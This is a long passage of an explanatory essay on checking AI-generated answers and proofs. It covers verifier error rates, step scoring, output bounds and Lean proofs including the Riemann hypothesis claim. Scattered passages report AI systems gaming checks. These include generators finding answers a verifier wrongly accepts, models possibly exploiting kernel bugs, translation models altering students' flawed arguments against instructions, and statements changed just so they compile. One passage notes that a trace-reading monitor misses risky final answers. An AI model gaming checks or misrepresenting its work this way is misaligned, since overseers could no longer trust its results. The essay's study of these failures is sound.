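Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers (a = 5%) and rejects no right ones (b = 0). If the generator is right 10% of the time, 1,000 answers include 100 right ones, which all pass, and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. An accepted answer is then right 100 times out of 145, or 69% of the time. If the generator is right only 1% of the time, 10 right answers pass along with about 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time. With the same verifier, accepted answers are less reliable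 when the problems are harder for the generator, and hard problems are where people most want a verifier.

With the error rates that Farrag measured for verdicts alone, an accepted program would be right 99.9% of the time if 90% of all the programs were right, but only about half the time if 1% were. Even that assumes the judge makes no more mistakes on hard problems than on easy ones. If a generator is right 1% of the time, a verifier could accept only about one in 10,000 wrong answers for the accepted answers to be right 99% of the time.

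Mahdavi and colleagues tested a judge that accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but 82% of the proofs it accepted were wrong. The formula also explains this result, since the judge was lenient and few proofs in that set were correct. A stricter judge can be useful even if it makes as many mistakes overall. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut one model's false acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but the model rejected more correct proofs and agreed with human graders no more often. If a fell from 5% to 2% while b rose from zero to 20%, an accepted answer from the 1% generator would be right 29% of the time instead of 17%.

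Another option is to measure precision directly. *Theoria* (2026) presents a system that certified 105 of 185 answers to expert-level questions. Of those 105, 96 strictly matched the answer key, a precision of 91%, or 100% on the most favourable reading of the other nine. These figures hold only for that mix of questions and that generator, since a harder mix would lower p.

More sampling makes matters worse, because each try gives a fallible verifier another chance to let a wrong answer through. Take the 1% generator and the verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers, and suppose that the system returns the first answer to pass:

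| | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible verifier, 1 try | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Fallible verifier, 50 tries | 16% | 79% | 5% |
| Sound verifier, 50 tries | 39% | 0% | 61% |

The extra tries turned a system that usually gave no answer into one that usually gives a wrong answer.

This calculation treats the verifier's mistakes as random, but real ones have patterns. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own. The bias may depend on the task, because *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026)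 found little or none when models decided whether to accept machine-verified corrections to their own drafts.

A second model helps less than one might hope because models' errors are not independent. If they were, two judges that each accept 5% of wrong answers would both accept the same one only 0.25% of the time. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. Mahdavi and colleagues likewise found that averaging several judges rarely beat the best single one.

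A generator can learn or search for answers that the verifier wrongly accepts, and the error rate measured on ordinary answers then no longer applies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore allows a model as the checker in its protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim has a limit that holds whatever strategy the other side uses. Average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't establish such a limit.

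### Scoring each step

A verifier that looks only at the final answer can miss faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a test on 32 questions, selected because a weaker model had answered them correctly only through invalid arguments. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with faulty reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with faulty reasoning.

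A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. It estimates the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, and the product of these estimates is the score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. Developers use these scores to rank finished solutions, to guide a search through partial ones, and as rewards in training.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that relying too heavily on these scores can make a search less accurate. The paper tests beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the highest scores. With a small generator and step scores from a process reward model, beam search averaged 46.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for a single unguided answer. On Olympiad and science questions, which lay outside the verifier's training data,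 wider searches eventually lowered accuracy. The highest-scoring of many candidates is likely to be one that the verifier overrated. Beam search remained competitive on problems like those in the verifier's training data.

Their own method leaves more to chance:

1. The generator proposes a next step. One model estimates whether the step is correct, and another estimates whether the solution can still reach the right answer.
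2. In the simplest version, a program multiplies the two estimates and accepts the step with that probability. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.6 give a 54% chance. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring high scores.
3. The system writes five full solutions this way and takes a majority vote on the answer.

The best version averaged 63.1%, against 60.7% for the strongest rival method and 56.2% for a plain vote over 25 solutions. Fadeeva and colleagues also prove that if the scores are exact, the chosen steps come close to an ideal distribution as the number of allowed proposals grows, but the theorem does not ensure that the scores are exact. The program also often reached its limit of five proposals, rejecting all five in about 46% of steps at the weakest setting and more often at stronger ones. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not guarantee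 correctness.

### A learned verifier with a proved error rate

*Verify to Amplify* includes a theorem about the mistakes a verifier makes when checking a chain of thought. The paper distinguishes soundness mistakes, in which the verifier places the first faulty step too late and accepts a bad step, from completeness mistakes, in which it places the first faulty step too early and rejects a good one.

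The learner starts with a set of candidate verifiers, one of which must be perfect. After each verdict, an expert reveals where the first error was, and the learner drops the candidates that got it wrong. If the learner follows the majority, every mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates, so with a million candidates it makes at most about 20 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a bad step can accept a step only when all remaining candidates do. In the worst case, it makes 999,999 mistakes, all of them needless rejections. For the family of verifiers that produces this worst case, allowing the learner to accept one bad step reduces the total to one mistake.

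The trained verifier then works with a generator that has at least some fixed chance of writing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. At 50% per step, the generator's chance of getting 20 steps right unaided could be as low as one in a million. The system instead lets it retry each step until the verifier accepts an attempt, and answers "I don't know" if none passes within a set number of tries. The theorem limits the probability that the system returns a wrong chain of thought. This limit accounts for the retries, so it avoids the problem with repeated sampling described above.

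However, it has demanding conditions. New problems must come from the same distribution as the training problems. The labels must come from an expert or from a complete list of the correct solutions to each training problem. The verifier must also train on how the generator responds to the verifier's verdicts. If it learns only from an expert's sessions, a needless rejection may later lead the generator to make an error that never came up in those sessions. Nobody knows how to confirm that a set of neural networks contains a perfect verifier of mathematical reasoning.

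Even when the conditions hold, the limit on wrong answers applies to all problems, not just those where the system accepts an answer. If the system answers only 2% of problems and returns a wrong answer on at most 1% of all problems, up to half of its answers could be wrong.

### Bounds on what a model will write

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely a model is to answer a given prompt with a response that satisfies a fixed rule. The rule can be any deterministic program that reads the finished response. One rule, for example, forbids any of 3,294 email addresses leaked from Enron. Because the method deals with one prompt at a time, it needs no assumption about where problems come from.

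The method keeps a tree of possible responses and their probabilities. At each step, it takes the most probable text it hasn't yet processed. If the text is unfinished, one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token, and the method adds each extension to the tree. If the text is finished, the method checks it against the rule. Suppose the finished responses that pass have a total probability of 62%, those that fail have 15%, and the remaining 23% is undecided. The true probability of satisfying the rule must then lie between 62% and 85%. These bounds are sound whenever the search stops, and searching further can only tighten them.

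Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the model satisfies the rule less than 90% of the time, so an upper bound of 85% certifies the prompt as risky. They tested five open models, with 300 prompts for each rule. On toxic language, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that sampled complete responses, with fewer forward passes. It took about two minutes per prompt. But it left many prompts unclassified, including 143 of the 300 for one model when the rule was about insecure code.

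They also applied it to the final answers of two reasoning models. When the code drafted in the reasoning trace followed the security rules, the final answer was still certifiably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A monitor that read only the trace would have missed these risky answers.

BEAVER's bounds apply only to the exact prompt, model weights and sampling settings examined, and computing them requires access to the model's token probabilities. The responses in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so bounding a full reasoning trace is far from feasible. The bounds are also only as meaningful as the rule being checked. For toxicity, the rule was a trained classifier, so BEAVER proved bounds on how often that classifier would flag a response, and the classifier can be wrong.

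## What machine-checked proof has added in mathematics

A model that judges written proofs can mistake tidy formatting for good reasoning, as the rule about triangles and hyphens showed. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing the proof in a formal language, because an ordinary program can then check every step regardless of style. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that such a check goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A person could in theory do it by hand, but there are so many steps that people leave it to computers. The four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture (about the densest way to pack spheres) and Fermat's Last Theorem are among the theorems that have formal proofs.

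### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the recent work uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, and the non-profit Lean FRO now maintains it. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics formalised in Lean, which new proofs can build on.

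A small example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Every even number is twice some number, so the theorem says that for any natural numbers m and n there is a k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. In Lean, the theorem and its proof can look like this:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat) :
    ∃ k, 2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * k := by
  refine ⟨m + n, ?_⟩
  exact (Nat.mul_add 2 m n).symm
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. The last two lines are tactics, which are commands for building a proof. The first tactic gives m + n as the value of k and leaves a gap, written `?_`. Lean then displays the remaining goal, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The second tactic fills the gap with the library fact that 2(m + n) = 2m + 2n, and `.symm` swaps the two sides.

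Lean turns the tactics into a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument:

```
fun m n => Exists.intro (m + n) (Eq.symm (Nat.mul_add 2 m n))
```

The kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks this term. It works much like a compiler that refuses to put a piece of text where a program needs a number, except that in Lean the "types" include mathematical statements:

1. `Nat.mul_add 2 m n` is a proof that 2(m + n) = 2m + 2n. The kernel has already checked this fact.
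2. `Eq.symm` takes a proof of an equation and returns a proof of the same equation with its sides swapped, in this case 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
3. `Exists.intro` needs a number k and a proof that 2m + 2n = 2k. The number supplied is m + n, and step 2 supplied the matching proof.
4. `fun m n` means that the argument works for every m and n, as the statement requires.

Suppose an author had mistakenly proposed m × n for k. The proof would then have to show that 2m + 2n = 2mn, but the term contains a proof of a different equation, so the kernel would reject the term.

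Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof term, whether a tactic found it through a long search or a language model guessed it from something similar in its training data. If either produces an incorrect proof, the kernel rejects it, so people can let an untrusted model write the proof. Lean is the sound verifier in a generate-and-test design, and unlike the plan validator for Blocksworld, it covers nearly all of mathematics.

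An author can still cheat in obvious ways, for example by adding a convenient axiom or by writing `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a gap in the proof. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and any use of `sorry` appears in that list.

### AlphaProof and the game of proving

Models can also train by writing proofs in Lean, because a program can check them. A program can't easily grade a proof in English, so training like that of DeepSeek's R1-Zero rewards only final answers.

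AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, treats proving as a game for one player. The position is the list of goals that remain, and a move is a tactic. Lean works out the next position or returns an error, and the game is won when no goals remain. The system has four main parts:

- **Problems.** Few problems existed in Lean, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million of them from English. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million formal statements in all. Many were mistranslations, but a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement to practise on. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one.
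- **Tree search.** A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more tactics each goal needs, and a search program explores the most promising ones. Some tactics split a goal in two. A proof by induction, for example, needs one proof for the starting case and another for the step from each number to the next. If the network expects these to take 3 and 12 more tactics, the search goes by the 12, because both must succeed.
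- **Reinforcement learning.** Whenever the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, the network trains on it and becomes better at suggesting tactics.
- **Extra training at test time.** For a very hard problem, the system generates a large number of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on those until it can solve the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. A companion program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed days of computing, while contestants have nine hours.

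The models that reached gold a year later worked in English, so expert graders had to read their proofs line by line. For AlphaProof, people only had to confirm that the problems were translated correctly.

### Formalising what people had already proved

AlphaProof's training required only statements in Lean. Translating a whole published proof into Lean is much harder, and until recently it was slow work for experts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI systems were still bad at it in May 2026, when Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks but the result was full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took 11 days and about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic's researchers could do it in 30 hours.

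The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and no single person had fully understood it. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable without endangering the theorem. That rate of about two per paper gives a rough idea of how many mistakes get past human referees.

Formalisation can also settle whether a long proof is right. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected proof grew to more than 500 pages, which few people would check in full. A formal verification confirmed the corrected proof in November 2026.

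In each of these cases, people wrote the mathematics first and AI translated it. But in two releases in autumn 2026, AI had produced the proofs as well.

### Hundreds of results at once

OpenAI had begun on a small scale in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented new results from an internal model. The model also wrote a Lean proof of each result. The tokens used to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total.

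On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups, after giving its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. By comparison, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing on one problem about fluids a month earlier, according to Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

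*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One 199-page paper proves that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. That paper has a Lean proof, and an outsider has replicated the check. Another paper settles whether any algorithm can tell which equations of a certain kind have solutions in fractions. It relies on two other papers from the same release, so a mistake in either could undermine it.

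Only some of the papers had Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate that 42% of the results had a complete one, while Quanta Magazine says about a third. Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London, says in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of the papers came with *some* Lean code. The estimates may differ partly because the code doesn't always cover the whole result. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more.

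Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and says that none of the three papers had Lean code. By itself, this is weak evidence that the Lean-checked papers are safer, because if 45% of papers have Lean code, three picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time. A better reason to think they are safer is that Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

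The size of the release makes checking more important. OpenAI's model failed on about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems. If the person or program judging the answers had accepted just 1% of those failures, about 36 of the published results, or nearly one in ten, would be wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figure, and four days was not enough for experts to read 722 papers. A Lean proof removes this doubt about a result, provided the Lean code proves the theorem stated in the paper.

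### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard rejects two simple reactions to AI-written Lean. Some people think that a paper with Lean code must be correct. Others point out that Lean has had a serious bug and that AI systems exploit weaknesses in tests, so they think the check means little. He recommends asking four questions before believing that a proof is right because Lean checked it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
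2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Lean will accept any well-formed statement, including the wrong one, so someone must check that the statement says what was intended. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. It looks right, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a mistake that weakens a statement can make it far too easy to prove. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on fluids does not correspond to the written one.

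A short statement is easy to compare with the original, but some statements rest on many definitions. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly in an AI-written library. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

AI-written proofs can be so large that they are hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox in case the code did something harmful, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. It compiled after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

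The third question is whether code that compiles proves the intended statement. For example, an author could define `RiemannHypothesis` to mean "true". The file's final line would then appear to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the kernel would accept it because "true" is easy to prove. A reader would be unlikely to notice this among millions of lines. To rule this out, someone else writes the intended statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and leaves the proof blank. A program called Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement.

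### When the kernel itself is wrong

The last of Buzzard's questions became urgent in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with the help of AI, that had no gaps and that the kernel accepted, but it was not a real disproof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

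An independent checker called nanoda, written separately in a different programming language, had also accepted the disproof. De Moura found that it had a different bug. Its developers had already fixed that bug, but Kumar's repository had passed a check by a week-old version. The false proof needed both bugs at once, so using a second checker was sensible, but only if it was up to date. The timing may have been a coincidence. One of the developers suspects that AI models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

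Models that can search for proofs can also search for faults in the proof checker, just as a generator can find answers that a learned verifier wrongly accepts. But the checker is a small program, so developers can repair a specific fault and can even prove that no faults of that kind remain.

In October, de Moura (2026) introduced con-leche, a proof checker that comes with its own proof of consistency, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from standard set theory, so con-leche can never accept a proof of "false" unless set theory is contradictory. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

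This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. De Moura also warns that the compiler that builds con-leche may have bugs. The developers therefore translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug could make both programs accept an invalid proof only if it existed in both languages' compilers. These checks don't give absolute certainty, but they leave far less to trust than a referee's reading of a long proof does.

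### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If true, it implies the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from the number mathematicians expect.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper, only a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. An English version had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument.

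The note gives only fragments of the mathematics. The argument builds on a method used to prove a similar hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, which relies on polynomials that vanish to a high order at many points. "Vanishing to a high order" has no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it. An expert guided Claude through the work repeatedly, whereas most of the results in OpenAI's October release needed one prompt.

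A 250,000-page argument would be almost worthless without a formal check. Even if only one page in 100,000 contained a fatal mistake, the chance that all 250,000 pages were sound would be about 8%, and nobody could read enough of them to find out.

Volunteers began checking the code at once. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof and answered each of the questions Buzzard had posted just over a week earlier.

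| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match? | The theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Volunteers isolated the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools found an exact match |
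| Does the proof exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron |

The statement was the easiest part to check because it fits in a line or two. It is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value at every point, so the formal statement excludes 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.

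*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks as they finished on the first day. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Con-leche checked the exported proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took 28 minutes on 80. Because the exported file contains only data, malicious code hidden in the Lean source could not interfere with these two checks.

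Two checkers failed at first to verify the whole proof. The older version of con-leche that came with Lean returned no verdict because it didn't support one type of definition in the proof. The current version, which supports it, accepted the proof. The other checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. These were failures of completeness, which took up the volunteers' time but did not risk accepting a false theorem.

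The accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported file. The communities' statement of 21 November lists the kernel among the checkers that had examined the file, but Maier reports that this run was still going on the morning of 22 November, and that Buzzard was waiting for the full Comparator run. The difference matters little, since the official kernel had already accepted each file separately and independent checkers had accepted the whole export.

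Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a Claude model helped to examine a proof that Claude had helped to write. The evidence is the output of conventional programs, which dozens of other people also ran. Claude's involvement in the checks would be worrying if the evidence were the model's opinion instead.

### Proofs that nobody understands yet

Three AI-assisted results in mathematics appeared on 20 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the mathematician Terence Tao's ranking of them by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a human-readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations for an ideal fluid can break down. Next came a readable but incomplete argument that the same can happen in the Navier–Stokes equations, which also include friction. The Riemann proof came last because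 it existed only in Lean.

Tao's ordering does not rank the results by how certain they are. The Riemann proof is the least digested of the three even though it had passed the strictest check, while an incomplete argument proves less even if it is easier to read.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The draft was organised for human readers, but its correctness was in doubt by the evening. By contrast, the Lean community had certified Alpöge's proof by the next day, although nobody could follow it.

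Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). He doesn't think he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

This is a fair description of what most people do when they accept a Lean proof. But the authority is unusually easy to test, because Sutherland published the exact commands, and anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check. Mathematicians who rely on a published theorem outside their own field usually trust one or two anonymous referees, whose work they can't repeat. Friedman's objection is stronger where it concerns reasons, because he could repeat the check without learning why the hypothesis is true.

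For some purposes, mathematicians don't need to know why a theorem is true. Thousands of published papers prove results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer need that assumption. In Lean, volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, a limit on how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. Maier reports that the combined proof passed a full Comparator run. The volunteers didn't need to understand the 17 million lines or the idea behind them.

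Other uses of the proof depend on an explanation. Alpöge also proved the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the broader families that number theorists care about. Extending the proof to those requires knowing which of its ingredients are essential and which are there only because of how Claude found it. The kernel checks all 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the same way, so it doesn't show which are essential. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument enormously, and plans to write it up properly and give talks.

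AI can also produce a readable account and a checked proof together. OpenAI's 199-page paper on the zeta function comes with a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery. Mathematicians can therefore study the paper's argument with little doubt that its main theorem is true.

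## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Mathematicians could accept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because its formal statement is short and uses definitions that experts had already examined. Most formal statements are longer, newer or harder to compare with what someone meant. A proof can establish the formal statement of a theorem, or show that a program or plan meets its formal specification, but it can't show that the formal version matches an intention that exists only in ordinary language or in someone's head. Every design that relies on verification has this weakness, whether the verifier is Lean, a plan validator or a checker of safety certificates.

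### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, along with a proof that it works. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification is part of the program. The line that starts with `ensures` describes what must be true of the output:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
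{
  b := [];
}
```

The specification requires that whenever position i comes before position j in the output b, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. This program returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no two numbers that could be out of order, so the program provably satisfies the specification.

An obvious repair is to require the output to be as long as the input. But then a program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. What we need is a condition that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times:

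```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With both conditions, the only acceptable output for 3, 1, 2 is 1, 2, 3. The specification now determines the output for every list of whole numbers, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tried every possible order would satisfy it, though a list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orders. If someone adapted the specification to sort emails by date, the program could put emails from the same day in any order, which may or may not be acceptable to the user.

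### A Lean proof that differs from the written one

When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it usually revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this process checks whether the result proves the theorem, but not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, Lean will reject a faithful translation, which pushes the system towards a different argument.

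In one test, GPT-6 Astra was given a flawed argument for a true statement and asked to write the argument in Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who assumed that Lean had checked the original argument would have wrongly concluded that it was correct.

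*LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system that checks students' proofs, measured the same effect. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, despite instructions to preserve mistakes, it corrected a student's small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, because the Lean version would not otherwise compile.

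The best-known mismatch is in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's agents first produced a written proof that solutions can break down. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version, according to OpenAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two versions differ in at least two places.

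One is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. To control the first m derivatives of the solution to a certain equation, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the function F that appears in it. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Both arguments split the functions into waves of different frequencies k:

1. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|.
2. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by up to about |k|ᵐ.
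3. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F means that its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
4. Together these leave 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite because the exponent is greater than 2.

The Lean version has an exponent of 4 in the last step. By this count the written estimate also holds, so the mismatch is not evidence of an error in the paper. The other difference, in a bound on a term involving pressure, is more substantial because the Lean bound depends on an extra quantity and comes from a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

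Their conclusion that a Lean check may offer "no confidence" in the written argument is a little strong, because the check at least shows that the argument doesn't lead to a false theorem. But they are right that it doesn't certify each step, so a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 elsewhere has to check it separately. As Torres notes, the Riemann proof avoids this problem because it has no written version to mistranslate.

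They also prove that perfectly faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If there is no such n, r is undefined. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation can set r to 1 and pass. No algorithm can always tell whether n exists. This is less discouraging than it sounds, since human translators have the same difficulty, and a translator can decline the task or add "suppose that n exists".

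### How often mathematical translations go wrong

Mistranslating a theorem is worse than mistranslating its proof, because any valid proof of the right statement still proves the theorem. For example, a continuous function on a non-empty compact set (such as an interval with its endpoints) has a maximum, meaning that for some x in the set, f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a version with the quantifiers swapped, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivial because x can be y itself. Another version omits the condition that the set is non-empty, which makes the statement false, so unlike the first version it can't be proved.

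Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations go wrong. They asked several systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the translations that compiled, and a translation passed only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. For translations by the two newest models, GPT-5.2 was the only grader.

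| System | Compiled | Compiled and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting model and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Human reviewers confirmed that most of the second system's rejected statements contained real errors, which affected 23.8% of all the statements. In one case, the original claim is that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. Many errors by other systems were cruder, such as replacing part of a statement with "true".

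Lean's error messages helped a great deal, but they also led to many of the bad translations, because a model can get a statement to compile by changing its meaning. When Zhang and colleagues added only this feedback to GPT-5.2, accepted translations rose from 45 to 127, while translations that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76.

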